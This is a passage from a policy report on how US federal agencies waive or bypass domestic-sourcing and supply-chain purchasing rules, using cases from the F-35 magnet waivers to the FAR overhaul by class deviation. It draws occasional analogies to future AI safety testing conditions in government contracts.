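GAO found mistakes in 6 of the 38 contracts it checked (16%). Agencies had recorded the wrong exception or waiver in three of them and the wrong origin in the other three. Homeland Security, for instance, had entered an $18 million contract for Italian aircraft parts as American-made. GAO did not choose the contracts at random, so the error rate across the government could be higher or lower.

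Some mistakes may also have let officials skip a required review. Veterans Affairs applied the trade waiver to two contracts worth $8,435 and $11,950, far below the $191,000 threshold that applied at the time. The contracting officers were generally unaware that the purchases were too small to qualify. To waive the rules on another ground, they might have needed a written finding or a superior's approval. The database did not block such entries. It also accepted a Homeland Security contract for German engines under the defence partner waiver, which civilian agencies cannot use.

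The database also recorded only one country of origin per contract, so foreign goods in a mostly American contract could go uncounted. It had no Buy American information for almost $1.9 billion of purchases by Health and Human Services. If all of that money had gone to foreign goods, the government-wide foreign share would have risen from 4% to about 5%. This gap alone would not change the overall picture, but the database cannot support fine comparisons between agencies or types of waiver.

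The National Taxpayers Union, which argues against protectionism in defence buying, reports in *Protectionism in US Defense Spending* that almost 97% of the Pentagon's procurement spending in fiscal 2017 went to domestic vendors. This share is based on who sold the goods or services, so it can include foreign products sold by American vendors.

### Did the Pentagon grant 300,000 waivers?

Critics of the Act's exceptions often cite a much larger number. Senator Murphy's office, in *Not Made in the USA* (2014), counted 307,123 Defense Department "waivers and exceptions" since fiscal 2007, with $176.8 billion going to foreign manufacturers. Most of the 307,123 were not waivers in the ordinary sense.

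The count combines eight categories, including trade agreements, commercial technology and use abroad. *Not Made in the U.S.A*, an October 2014 version from Murphy's office, breaks down the 274,186 cases counted by then. Use abroad made up 68% and partner countries 21%. Non-availability accounted for 4%, and unreasonable cost and individual public-interest findings for less than 1% each.

The October report does not specify whether these are shares of cases or of money. A separate chart shows fewer than 2,500 non-availability waivers a year, which is consistent with shares of cases. If they are shares of cases, about 11,000 of the 274,186 were for non-availability, or roughly 1,600 a year. Adding the cost and public-interest findings brings the total to at most about 16,000, or about 6% of the 274,186.

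The October version called all 274,186 cases "waivers". The later version changed this to "waivers and exceptions", but by then the simpler wording had spread. In *DOD has Buy America Waivers Piling Up*, McMullan wrote on a manufacturing advocacy site that the department had "granted 274,186 waivers", although the article also mentioned the eight exemptions.

The overseas exception to the Buy American Act covered $5 billion of the Defense Department's $6 billion in foreign purchases in the year before Murphy proposed an amendment to narrow it. Murphy's office complained that the exception made the Act "almost meaningless" while the United States was fighting two wars. Counting only individual waivers would have missed this effect completely. Murphy had already introduced a bill to abolish the exception. *Murphy Introduces Buy American Amendment to Defense Authorization Bill* describes the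 later proposal, which would have limited the exception to goods urgently needed for national security.

Whether these purchases are called waivers matters for policy, though, because telling officials to sign fewer waivers would have had no effect on the 68% of cases where nobody had to sign one. Only a change to the rule could affect those cases.

### Central review since 2021

In January 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14005, which created a Made in America Office inside OMB and required agencies to send it their proposed waivers. If the office thinks a waiver conflicts with law or policy, it returns the proposal to the agency head, and a White House process settles any remaining disagreement. The office had only 12 staff in June 2023, nine of them on loan from other agencies.

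The order also called for a public website. Agencies enter proposed waivers through a standard digital form, according to the White House's *Guidance Memo Improving the Transparency of Made in America Waivers* (2021). Under the infrastructure law of November 2021, an agency must post a waiver request and allow at least 15 days for public comment before it can grant a waiver for a contract. That gives an American manufacturer time to point out that it already makes the product. Agencies with an urgent and unforeseen need can skip the wait, but must report the waiver within 30 days of signing the contract.

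GAO found 745 waivers on the site in June 2023, some of them still proposals. Of these, 638 (86%) were for contracts where the agency could not find a suitable American product, 24 were for urgent needs, and 83 were for grants. More than half of the waivers were for laboratory equipment and supplies, and Health and Human Services reported 30% of the total.

The site listed no public-interest waivers for contracts, although the Defense Department's agreements with partner countries are justified on public-interest grounds and covered $2.9 billion of purchases in 2017. Its categories also left out exemptions for trade agreements, use abroad and commercial technology. The site therefore had detailed information about purchases such as microscopes, but almost none about the exemptions that had accounted for most of the money.

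Waivers for unreasonable cost were missing because OMB had not yet approved the form for reporting them. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the military, said it used waivers for shipping containers because American ones cost too much. The site listed a container waiver under a title of letters and numbers that a container manufacturer would be unlikely to search for.

The same agency had also granted 15 non-availability waivers in 2022 without posting them or sending them for review. When it discovered the mistake, it told OMB, which refused to accept waivers after the contracts had been signed, so the 15 waivers stayed off the public record. OMB saw little value in reviewing them so late. That is reasonable, since the purchases had already happened, but the public would still have benefited from knowing about the waivers.

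GAO made nine recommendations, seven to OMB and two to GSA. GAO's tracking page lists three as carried out. Agencies now link to their grant waivers, OMB has reminded them to post these on the central site, and GSA has tested the site with four users from industry. Six recommendations remain open. In September 2025 OMB said it planned no further action on four of them:

- setting a date for agencies to start reporting unreasonable-cost waivers
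- creating a procedure for correcting errors
- telling agencies how to publish the results of their compliance audits
- measuring whether the website works

The last two open recommendations were for OMB and GSA to agree in writing on the site's future. In January 2026 GSA said work had paused while the administration considered changes to the programme. GSA had spent about $6 million on the site by 2023 and estimated that an overhaul would cost another $8 million to $12 million.

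### Did central review reduce waivers?

The available figures cannot establish how often Buy American rules are waived. *Who Abuses The Buy American Act Waiver The Most?*, a study on an advocacy site, used federal procurement data to count contract actions citing a waiver or exception. It found more than 27,000 in 2020 and nearly 24,000 in 2024, a drop of about a tenth. But the count combines waivers with exceptions such as the one for commercial technology, which central review does not cover, and fewer contract actions may not mean less spending.

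The website's figures are also hard to compare with Murphy's, because the two sources probably count different things. The Pentagon alone recorded about 1,600 non-availability cases a year between 2007 and 2013, while the website listed 638 for the whole government over about 19 months, or roughly 400 a year. Central review may have contributed to the difference. But a single posted waiver can cover many later orders, while the older numbers appear to count individual purchases. The website also included proposals that agencies might never have used.

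Defence purchases of foreign goods had already fallen sharply before the new office existed. They averaged about $23 billion a year in fiscal 2007 to 2013 by Murphy's figures, but were $6.4 billion in 2017 by GAO's. Murphy's office credited his campaign with a fall in waivers, but it also noted that the totals had declined as the wars wound down. The wars seem the better explanation, because overseas purchases dominate the count.

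Changes to the rules can also affect waiver counts. A product with 62% American parts counted as domestic in 2023 but as foreign under the later 65% test. An agency that kept buying it might then need a waiver, so a stricter definition can raise the count even if officials are no more lenient. The higher price preferences tend to lower the count, because fewer American bids are judged unreasonably expensive.

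Central review could also work without leaving much evidence, because a contracting officer who expects the office to object may look harder for an American supplier and never submit a request. The website was meant to help by showing manufacturers what the government could not find from American suppliers. About 7,100 people visited the waivers page between November 2022 and May 2023, staying for two minutes on average, but OMB could not tell how many worked for manufacturers rather than the government.

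A fairer test would compare the foreign share of covered purchases before and after 2021. Congress has required some of the data. *Title 41—Public Contracts* (GovInfo) requires OMB to report the government's total purchases of foreign-made goods for fiscal 2022 through 2026, with an exception for the intelligence agencies. Even a complete series would show only whether foreign purchases fell, not how much of the change was due to central review rather than the new content and price rules.

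Illegal purchases are even harder to count, and waiver figures miss them when no one notices that a product is foreign. The Pentagon inspector general's *DoD Compliance with the Buy American Act* (July 2024) examined LED lighting projects after complaints that contractors were installing foreign products that violated the Act. It found deficiencies in how officials had documented non-compliant lights. A year later, GAO reported that the Defense Department had limited information about its foreign suppliers and had not tested what it would cost to require more of it.

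### Infrastructure grants

The 2021 infrastructure law also included the Build America, Buy America Act, which extends domestic preferences to infrastructure that agencies fund through grants. The act covers iron, steel, manufactured products and construction materials. An agency can waive the preference if American products are unavailable, if they would raise the cost of the whole project by more than 25%, or if the waiver serves the public interest.

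Public-interest waivers, which are absent from the list for contracts, made up 67 of the 83 grant waivers that GAO counted in June 2023. Some are very broad, such as EPA's waivers for Indian tribes and Pacific island territories, which last until January 2030. EPA also lists waivers for individual projects, including one for pumps at a municipal authority in Towanda, Pennsylvania. In a simple count, the pump waiver and a five-year waiver for tribes each count as one.

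Agencies also have to check what grant recipients buy. A 2026 inspector general's report on the Department of Housing and Urban Development found that four programme offices had spent years implementing the law without an agency-wide plan to monitor compliance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Buy America, Trust America* (2026). Without monitoring, a recipient could use foreign steel without requesting a waiver, which would make the department's waiver record look better.

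### Changes in 2026

In a May 2026 post, President Trump promised to end Buy American "waiver loopholes". *Trump Turns Up Heat on Federal Agencies Over 'Buy American' Rules* (Miami Herald, 2026) pointed out that the post announced no new criteria, thresholds or instructions to contracting officers. In June, GSA asked companies about new approaches to compliance, including how well contractors understand the calculation of domestic parts, according to *GSA Releases RFI on New Approaches to Buy American Act Compliance, Representation* (Bennet, 2026).

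The rewrite of the FAR may have a more lasting effect. OPM, the government's personnel agency, has adopted a version of the new chapter on foreign purchases that includes central review and public posting of non-availability waivers. If the final rule keeps this text, a future president could not end the review just by revoking the 2021 order. However, OPM's list of highlights mentions only non-availability waivers, which the website already covered best.

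The standing waivers for other countries are also under pressure. On 16 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's memorandum on Canadian goods, *Restoring Reciprocity in Government Procurement* (2026). He directed OMB and the Trade Representative to identify Canadian products that civilian agencies could stop buying, and OMB to notify agencies of American alternatives. Edwards notes that the instruction applies only where it is consistent with existing law. Canada belongs to the WTO agreement, so shutting its products out of large purchases could lead to a trade dispute and retaliation against American suppliers.

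## Do stricter waiver provisions lead to fewer waivers?

Stricter provisions have made waivers narrower and more expensive for suppliers, but there is little evidence that they make waivers rarer. Pentagon officials who waive the rule on specialty metals have to justify the decision in writing, tell Congress and make the supplier fix the problem. They have still twice accepted F-35 fighters containing banned Chinese magnets, about ten years apart. In the few cases that allow a comparison, the number of waivers seems to depend mostly on how hard the rule is to comply with.

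### The waiver for specialty metals

Since the early 1970s Congress has restricted where weapons makers can get specialty metals, such as titanium, some steel alloys and the samarium-cobalt alloy used in high-performance magnets. The metal generally has to come from the United States or an approved partner country. GAO's *Specialty Metals* (2014), an audit of the Pentagon's waivers, explains that the aim is to keep a domestic metals industry that can meet military needs. The rule is mainly about industrial capacity, whereas Section 889 is about espionage.

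In January 2008, Congress added a national-security waiver to the U.S. Code's *Requirement to buy strategic materials critical to national security from American sources*. Its terms are much tighter than those for DNI waivers of Section 889. An official must determine in writing that accepting the item is "necessary to the national security interests of the United States". The determination must specify how many items it covers and for how long. The defence committees in Congress must receive it beforehand, or within seven days afterwards if the need is urgent.

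The Pentagon must also decide whether the supplier broke the rule knowingly and wilfully. Either way, the supplier must produce and carry out a plan for complying in future. If the breach was knowing and wilful, the Pentagon must consider suspending the supplier or barring it from contracts.

According to GAO, the department can use this waiver only after someone has discovered a breach, and only to accept products it has already ordered. A company can't ask in advance for permission to design a new radar around Chinese magnets.

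GAO found six waivers between 2009 and 2014.

| Weapon and part | Date of waiver | Cause of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Missile-3 Block II-A | August 2012 | An international agreement did not address the metals rule |
| F-35 radar | November 2012 | The subcontractor's purchase orders did not cite the current clause |
| F-16 radar | March 2013 | The subcontractor's purchase orders did not cite the current clause |
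| F-35 parts for positioning doors and landing gear | April 2013 | Neither the prime contractor's nor the subcontractor's orders cited the current clause |
| B-1 bomber radar | May 2013 | The subcontractor's purchase orders did not cite the current clause |
| Ground/Air Task Oriented Radar | March 2014 | The government's own contract did not cite the current clause |

Six waivers in about five years is a small number given how many weapons the Pentagon buys. But many purchases never need a waiver, because the rule exempts most electronic components, many off-the-shelf products, small purchases and goods for use abroad.

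Five of the six waivers were also needed because a rule became stricter. Before 2009 the Pentagon allowed foreign magnets inside electronic components, under an exception for products with only trace amounts of specialty metal. Congress ended that exception in the same 2008 law that created the waiver. Three companies failed to update their purchasing processes and kept buying magnets that had become illegal. They seem not to have noticed the change, and nothing suggests that they were counting on a waiver.

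In the B-1 and F-16 radar waivers, the Pentagon required the contractors to compensate the Air Force and prohibited them from charging the government for the costs of non-compliance. The contractors for those two aircraft and for the F-35 also submitted plans for future compliance. But the Pentagon had not suspended or barred anyone by the time of the audit. In two cases it had cleared suppliers of deliberate wrongdoing without an investigation, and investigations in the other four were still pending.

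The sixth waiver turned out to be unnecessary. The Ground/Air Task Oriented Radar programme requested it because the contractor did not expect to have compliant parts in time. Then the programme fell behind schedule, the contractor used the delay to obtain compliant parts, and it asked to withdraw the request. A deadline extension would have solved the problem.

### Why the Pentagon accepted the F-35's magnets

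The F-35 cases began in August 2012, when Northrop Grumman found non-compliant Japanese magnets in the radar it builds for the jet. It told Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, which told the Pentagon. A search of the aircraft's other parts turned up Chinese magnets, some costing $2 each, according to a Reuters investigation in the Lincoln Daily News (2014).

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, granted waivers that applied to parts on 115 test, training and production aircraft. Documents seen by Reuters show that Kendall wanted to keep production and testing on schedule, avoid millions of dollars in retrofit costs, and let the Marine Corps start using the jet in combat from mid-2015. In one case, replacing the Chinese magnets would have cost $10.8 million and taken about 25,000 hours, roughly a year's work for a dozen people.

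In August 2022, the Pentagon's contract management agency reported a Chinese alloy in a magnet inside the F-35's turbomachine, a Honeywell device that helps start the engine. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s on 31 August. According to Defense News' *DoD inks waiver for deliveries of F-35s, halted over Chinese material*, the alloy came from a fifth-tier supplier. Lockheed bought the turbomachine from Honeywell, which was itself several companies removed from the firm that supplied the alloy.

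On 8 October William LaPlante, who then held Kendall's old job, signed a waiver for 126 aircraft. It would run until the Pentagon accepted the last of them, which Defense Daily reported would likely happen on 31 October 2023. Honeywell agreed to find another source for the alloy, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Pentagon Waiver, Deliveries Resume of New F-35s With Chinese Magnets* reported that compliant parts were expected on new jets as early as November. Aircraft already in service kept their existing magnets.

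Both times, the Pentagon had to either accept a finished fighter with a cheap illegal part or do without the fighter, at least for a while. Refusing would have delayed the jets immediately, and Kendall argued that the military would have to keep older and less capable aircraft flying in the meantime. Refusing might eventually have taught suppliers to check their magnets, but it would not have created an American magnet factory.

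The security risk was also small. The Pentagon said in 2022 that the magnet could not transmit information or harm the aircraft, and Bill Greenwalt, a former defence official, made a similar point about the earlier magnets, which had no programmable hardware. Officials could defend the waivers on these facts, but the same reasoning would justify a waiver for almost any minor part of a major weapon, so suppliers of such parts have little reason to fear that the Pentagon will reject the whole product.

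An untested AI model built into a military system would put officials in much the same position. If the system already worked and troops depended on it, the harm from removing the model would be obvious, while the risk of keeping it would be uncertain. However, nobody can change where a magnet came from, but evaluators can still test a model after the agency has started using it. A waiver for an AI safety condition could therefore postpone the test without cancelling it. Evaluators might then find a serious problem in a system that the agency can no longer easily switch off.

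#### What the safeguards achieved

The safeguards worked better in 2022 than in 2013. The Pentagon first told Congress about the earlier magnets in what Reuters called a "little-noticed written statement", which did not name the companies or reveal that some of the parts were Chinese. In 2022 it publicly stopped deliveries for more than five weeks and sent Congress a copy of the waiver, according to Breaking Defense (2022). The waiver was limited to 126 aircraft, and the supplier had to change its source.

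The plans for future compliance were less successful at finding other breaches. AviationPros' *F-35 Deliveries To Resume After Chinese Alloy Prompted Halt* (2022) reports that the turbomachine magnet had been in the F-35 since 2003. If the alloy was Chinese from the start, the search of the aircraft's parts a decade before the halt missed it, though it found other magnets from Honeywell.

GAO warned in 2014 that the Pentagon had no means of sharing lessons from waivers with other weapons programmes and suppliers. The department agreed to publish the non-sensitive details. Sharing mattered because Northrop's discovery in the F-35 radar had led contractors to check related radars and find breaches in the F-16, the B-1 and the Ground/Air Task Oriented Radar.

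Congress has since loosened the waiver rules slightly. Until December 2024, nobody below the Deputy Secretary of Defense or the under secretary in charge of acquisition could sign a waiver. Now the Army, Navy and Air Force secretaries can approve waivers for their own programmes, or delegate the decision to their senior acquisition executives, who are closer to the programmes that would suffer from a refusal. The same law widened the exception for metals that the Pentagon can't buy when needed, so it now also applies when compliant metal is available but not at "a reasonable price".

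### Stricter waivers for Chinese minerals

A separate law, 10 U.S.C. 4872, bans samarium-cobalt and neodymium magnets, tungsten, tantalum and molybdenum from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It will also cover gallium and germanium starting in December 2027. Its national-security waiver closely resembles the one for specialty metals. The Pentagon can also grant a non-availability waiver if a contractor cannot get compliant material when needed at a reasonable price.

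A July 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) complained that the law's wide waiver powers had left a gap between what it says and what the Pentagon enforces. President Trump's order of 20 July, the White House's *Securing America’s Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (2026), tries to close it. From 1 January 2027, a contractor seeking a non-availability waiver will generally need a plan approved by the Pentagon. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the plan must do the following:

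- identify the banned source
- document "exhaustive efforts" to find a legal one, or otherwise establish that none is available
- explain how the contractor will remove the banned material
- set a strict timetable

A contractor that has no approved American supplier must show that it is paying to qualify one, which means testing the supplier's material and approving it for use in the weapon. National-security waivers will require the same kind of plan, or a request to the President's National Security Advisor. The order also directs the Pentagon to pursue contractors that lie in their applications or deliberately fail to carry out their plans.

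These are among the most demanding waiver terms in federal purchasing, but they take effect on 1 January, the same day that compliance gets harder. The ban now covers only material melted or produced in one of the four countries. From that date it will also cover material mined, refined or separated there, so an American magnet made from Chinese rare earths could fall under the ban.

Domestic supply is far too small to replace Chinese magnets across the economy. American demand for neodymium magnets was about 48,000 tonnes in 2025, and domestic sources supplied 300 tonnes, according to Reuters figures reported by The Oregon Group, an investment site. The Pentagon needs only part of that total, so the comparison exaggerates its problem, but major American mineral suppliers said they would not be ready by January. Christopher Tang of UCLA argued in *Supply-Chain Restrictions for Defense Contractors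 Should Be Phased in, Not Rushed* (IndustryWeek, 2026) that the order would hurt defence production for years.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Pentagon had told its main contractors to expect waivers in urgent cases, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Intends to Allow Use of Chinese Critical Minerals Despite Official Ban* (2026). Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, munitions and engines needed for the conflict with Iran using only domestic and allied materials, according to *أمريكا تسمح باستخدام المعادن الحيوية الصينية رغم حظر ترمب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah.

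The Pentagon may still demand a full plan from every applicant, which would comply with the order. But a promise of waivers weeks before a rule takes effect changes what suppliers expect. Shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, fell by as much as 9% after the news. A brief fall in one company's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors thought waivers would reduce demand for American magnets. If they are right, the companies that invested in meeting the rule will lose the most.

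### The Jones Act before and after 2021

The Jones Act of 1920, a shipping law rather than a purchasing rule, requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed. It is useful here because Congress narrowed the power to waive it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which allows a rough comparison of waivers before and after.

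The Department of Homeland Security must grant a waiver when the Secretary of Defense requests one. Before the amendment, the Secretary only had to consider the waiver necessary in the interest of national defence. Now the waiver must also address "an immediate adverse effect on military operations". Homeland Security can also issue a waiver on its own initiative, but only after the Maritime Administration has determined that no suitable American ships are available. Congress limited waivers of this second kind to 10 days, with extensions up to a total of 45.

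Before 2021, administrations granted broad waivers after major hurricanes, including Katrina in 2005, Sandy in 2012, and Harvey, Irma and Maria in 2017. The first waivers after the amendment were much narrower. When a cyberattack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, Homeland Security granted waivers to individual companies. In September 2022, after Hurricane Fiona, it granted them for particular fuel shipments to Puerto Rico.

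That looks like the effect Congress wanted, although the pipeline was down for only a few days and the government might have acted narrowly anyway. The war with Iran was a harder test. In March 2026 the White House announced a 60-day waiver for oil, gas and some other goods, which it presented as a way to ease disruption in the oil market. Sixty days is longer than Homeland Security can allow on its own initiative, so the waiver must have relied on the defence route.

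The amendment therefore seems to have limited waivers in small emergencies but not in a large one. Congress put time limits on only one of the two waiver routes and relied on a stricter test for the other. The officials who apply that test are also the ones who want the waiver, and during a war they can describe almost any fuel shortage as a threat to military operations.

### Kaspersky, a ban with no waiver

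Congress can also leave out the waiver power, as it did in section 1634 of the fiscal 2018 defence act. Since 1 October 2018, that section has barred every federal agency from using products or services from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, because of concern that Russian intelligence could exploit them.

Removal was already well under way by then. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to find Kaspersky products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60, and start removing them after 90. About 15% of the agencies that reported back had found any, so most of the government had nothing to remove. The rest could switch to one of several competing antivirus products.

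The harder cases involved Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Homeland Security's order excluded these products, but the statute covers anything that Kaspersky developed even in part. An agency could easily own such a product without knowing it. With no waiver available, an agency that found one late had to remove it or break the law, so it had some incentive not to look very hard. By allowing no waivers, Congress kept them from weakening the rule, but it also lost the record they would have provided of where compliance was difficult.

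### Phasing in the battery ban

Section 842 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, signed in December 2025, bars the Pentagon from buying advanced batteries if certain foreign companies, including Chinese ones, own, refine or produce the batteries, their cells or their key components. The ban applies first to new weapons programmes and later to standard batteries and existing programmes, according to King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026). Some off-the-shelf products for office, medical and other non-tactical uses are exempt. Waivers are temporary and available only if the Pentagon can't otherwise meet a mission need.

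Starting with new programmes makes sense given the F-35 cases. An engineer still designing a drone can choose a legal battery at little extra cost, but replacing the battery in a finished drone may mean redesigning and retesting the drone. If the phase-in works, fewer finished weapons will contain banned batteries when the rule reaches existing programmes, so officials will have fewer waivers to consider. But the mission-need test could be easy to meet, because a weapon cannot carry out its mission without a battery.

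Two other bans in the same act use different limits. A ban on Chinese-controlled computer and printer makers applies to 10% of the Pentagon's purchases in fiscal 2026 and rises to 100% in 2029. A ban on certain biotechnology companies lets an agency issue one-year waivers with a single 180-day extension, and the OMB director must approve each, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Existing contracts are exempt from the biotechnology ban for five years, so agencies will not need waivers for many of the hardest cases.

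Congress also made some waivers easier to get. Until January 2028, a contractor that discovers a banned item while investigating its own supply chain, and reports it promptly, may qualify for an interim waiver. The Pentagon must find that the item poses no security, safety or flight risk, and the contractor must look for a legal supplier and show that it did not break the rule deliberately. The provision will probably increase the number of recorded waivers, but that could still be an improvement, because a company that expects to lose its contract for reporting a Chinese magnet may avoid investigating where its magnets come from.

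### Can the wording explain the number of waivers?

The number of waivers granted under the specialty-metals law depends on how hard companies look for breaches as well as how strict officials are. The Pentagon grants these waivers only after someone has discovered a breach, so an industry that never checks its suppliers would need no waivers. Three of the six waivers that GAO found followed from a single discovery in the F-35 radar. If the count falls after Congress tightens the terms, suppliers may be complying, officials may be refusing more requests, or companies may have stopped reporting problems.

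Some rules are also much harder to comply with than others. Replacing antivirus software is much easier than building a rare-earth industry, and that alone could explain why agencies coped without a Kaspersky waiver while the Pentagon was promising mineral waivers before the stricter rules began. Congress may be more willing to leave out a waiver when it expects compliance to be easy. If so, the strictest provisions will tend to have the best records even if their wording has no effect.

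The minerals ban breaks that pattern. Washington tightened both the ban and its waiver terms although American suppliers were not ready, and the Pentagon responded by telling contractors to expect waivers. Under the Jones Act's narrower waiver provision, local fuel shortages did not lead to waivers, but a war that disrupted the world's oil supply did. In both cases, the pressure to grant a waiver came from a shortage that stricter wording could not fix. Two cases are limited evidence, but the Section 889 waivers fit the same explanation, since the need for them lasted longest in countries with no compliant phone network.

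A provision's wording has a clearer effect on what each waiver contains than on how many are granted. LaPlante's F-35 waiver listed 126 aircraft, and the law required a plan to replace the alloy. Section 889 doesn't require a DNI waiver to include a quantity limit or a plan, and the Pentagon's waiver covered whole categories of products.

To find out whether strict terms also prevent waivers, researchers would need to know how many requests officials refused and how many companies decided not to apply. GAO's audit counted only the waivers the Pentagon granted. The same gap makes it hard to judge the central review of Buy American waivers, and it would make the waiver terms of an AI safety condition hard to judge unless agencies had to record refusals as well as approvals.

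## How can agencies drop a requirement without a waiver?

Agencies can depart from the regulation that contains a requirement, OMB can withdraw the requirement for everyone, or officials can fail to apply it. All three have happened since 2022, and a count of waivers would have missed every case. Nearly all agencies adopted a rewritten FAR before the government formally proposed the changes. OMB used a two-page memorandum to end its requirement that software suppliers provide a security declaration. GSA bought 150 Chinese-made cameras that trade law should have ruled out, without the formal finding that could have allowed the purchase.

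### Deviations from the FAR

A class deviation, which covers more than one contract, usually involves more people than an individual deviation for a single contract. At most civilian agencies, the official who signs it must first consult the chair of a council of civilian agencies, unless the matter is too urgent, according to *Deviations From The FAR*, a 2023 guide by Mansfield, a consultant who used to teach defence contracting. The senior procurement executives of the Army, Navy and Air Force can approve many class deviations themselves, but not those that would impose significant costs on contractors or alter requirements set by statute.

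Outsiders can see some deviations but not others. When an officer rewords a mandatory clause with permission, the word "DEVIATION" must appear after the clause's date. An omitted clause has no date to mark, and the justification for an individual deviation stays in the contract file. A supplier would probably need the agency's records to check whether anyone had approved the change.

Courts have refused to enforce some unapproved deviations. In a 2002 case that Mansfield describes, a contracting officer added a term that could have turned an advance payment from a loan into a gift. The appeals court held that the term was void because it contradicted a mandatory clause. A weaker AI testing clause might therefore not protect a supplier that negotiated it with an officer who lacked authority.

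Agencies mostly use class deviations to apply a new rule before formal rulemaking is finished, so the number of deviations is also a poor measure of how often requirements lapse. Some deviations make rules stricter. The Pentagon once issued an internal memorandum requiring more companies to certify their costs when they were the only bidder, over 19 months before it made the change in its regulations. Other deviations outlast their purpose, and in May 2023 the Pentagon still listed one from October 2010 as active.

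#### Rewriting the whole FAR by deviation

In 2025 agencies used class deviations to replace the FAR part by part. An executive order had called for removing any provision that no statute required, unless it was "essential to sound procurement". On 2 May, *Deviation Guidance to Support the Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Blum, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2025) explained how agencies should do this. It came from senior officials at OMB, the Pentagon, GSA and NASA, the agencies that control the FAR.

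The FAR Council would post replacement text for each part on a website. Each agency would then adopt the text as a class deviation, generally within 30 days. An agency that left the text unchanged would need no further approval. Blum and colleagues encouraged agencies to keep their deviations in force until the council amended the FAR.

Virtually every agency adopted the replacement text, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. The Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) replaced 14 earlier memoranda with a single deviation for all the revised parts. Agencies had been buying under the new text for months when the council published its first formal proposals on 23 June 2026, nearly 14 months after it released the first replacement text. OMB (2026) said these proposals would "begin the formal process" of putting the changes into the FAR.

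The legal basis for this is uncertain. A statute requires agencies to publish significant purchasing policies for public comment before they take effect, except in urgent cases. The National Law Review points out that the council posted its model text online but did not publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Even before the overhaul, Mansfield wrote that agencies tended to ignore the publication requirement when they issued class deviations. Trial judges had ruled against unpublished deviations on fuel prices, but an appeals court reversed the leading decision in 2005 on other grounds. Anyone suing over a deviation that dropped an AI testing clause would be relying on unsettled law.

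Some of the text that agencies dropped was about public comment. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a deviation that removed the FAR's procedures for public participation, which DHS listed as non-statutory. The statute on publication still applied, but contracting staff no longer had the FAR's instructions on the subject.

The Section 889 ban survived the overhaul because a deviation cannot override a statute. An AI testing clause with no statute behind it would have survived only if the FAR Council had judged it "essential to sound procurement". The FAR itself also forbids deviations from certain accounting standards, so an agency that wants relief from them has to apply for a waiver.

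The overhaul also made it harder for one agency to deviate alone. Under the FAR Council's *Part 1* (2025), an agency that wants its own class deviation generally needs the council's approval, unless it is carrying out a law or presidential instruction specific to that agency. The council has five business days to respond, or 24 hours if the request is urgent. If it misses the deadline, which could easily happen while it is rewriting the entire FAR, the agency may go ahead.

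### The software security attestation

The closest precedent for an AI safety attestation lasted less than four years. In 2020 hackers reached government networks through software made by the company SolarWinds. OMB responded in 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to get a signed declaration, or attestation, from software producers that they followed secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the government's cybersecurity agency wrote a standard form for these attestations. A companion memorandum, M-23-16, later updated the policy.

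Agencies could ask for extensions and temporary waivers of the requirement. The attestation relied on the producers' word, which made it cheaper than government testing.

On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew both memoranda. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) argued that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also said it had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected the threat from insecure hardware.

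Vought gave no figures on costs, security breaches or the number of waivers and extensions, so the first two reasons are hard to judge. Some independent evidence supports doubting declarations that nobody checks. GSA's inspector general looked at 23 contracts that had banned technology on them, and every contractor had declared that it neither supplied nor used such products. But OMB did not replace the declarations with inspections. The point about hardware is a reason to add a hardware requirement, but it does little to justify dropping the software requirement.

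Agencies still have to keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may keep using the old attestation form, and they may require suppliers to provide a list of a program's components on request. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the result as a shift from uniform requirements to a "decentralized, agency-specific approach". A supplier might now need an attestation for one agency but not for another, though the policy could still work well at an agency with a strong security team.

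An AI safety attestation could end the same way. It would probably also require a company to declare how it develops its product, and a president who wanted to act quickly might well impose it through OMB. A later OMB director could call it unproven and too uniform, and end it for every supplier on the same day. The software policy ended even though its waivers should have made it less burdensome. Anyone monitoring an AI rule only through its waivers would see nothing unusual before the rule ended.

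Putting the condition in the FAR would slow this down, though perhaps by less than it used to. Under the council's 2025 text, any section not required by statute expires after four years unless the council renews it. The June 2026 proposal drops automatic expiry, so only a new rulemaking could remove a clause from the FAR. Existing contracts would normally keep a removed clause until someone modified them. But the council could publish a notice that the government would no longer enforce the clause, which would end the duty in all those contracts at once.

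Some AI purchases may never be subject to the condition. The FAR exempts commercial products from certain clauses, and agencies can also use other transaction agreements, a type of contract to which most of the FAR does not apply.

### Purchases that broke the rules

Neither a deviation nor an OMB memorandum can lift a statutory ban. But a ban depends on buyers and sellers complying with it, and GSA's inspector general has documented two cases in which they did not follow the rules.

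#### The conference cameras

The first concerns the cameras, which an American company makes in China. Section 889 did not ban them, because the company is not Chinese. But the Trade Agreements Act ruled out Chinese goods for a purchase of this size unless the head of the buying office found that no adequate product was available from the United States or an approved country.

GSA's technology staff asked for 70 of the cameras in March 2022 for a pilot project to update its conference rooms. The contracting officer asked the staff to justify the brand and made the decision herself, without obtaining the required finding. The staff told her that no comparable camera complied with the trade rules, but they had already evaluated one that did, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Purchased Chinese-Manufactured Videoconference Cameras and Justified It Using Misleading Market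 Research* (2024).

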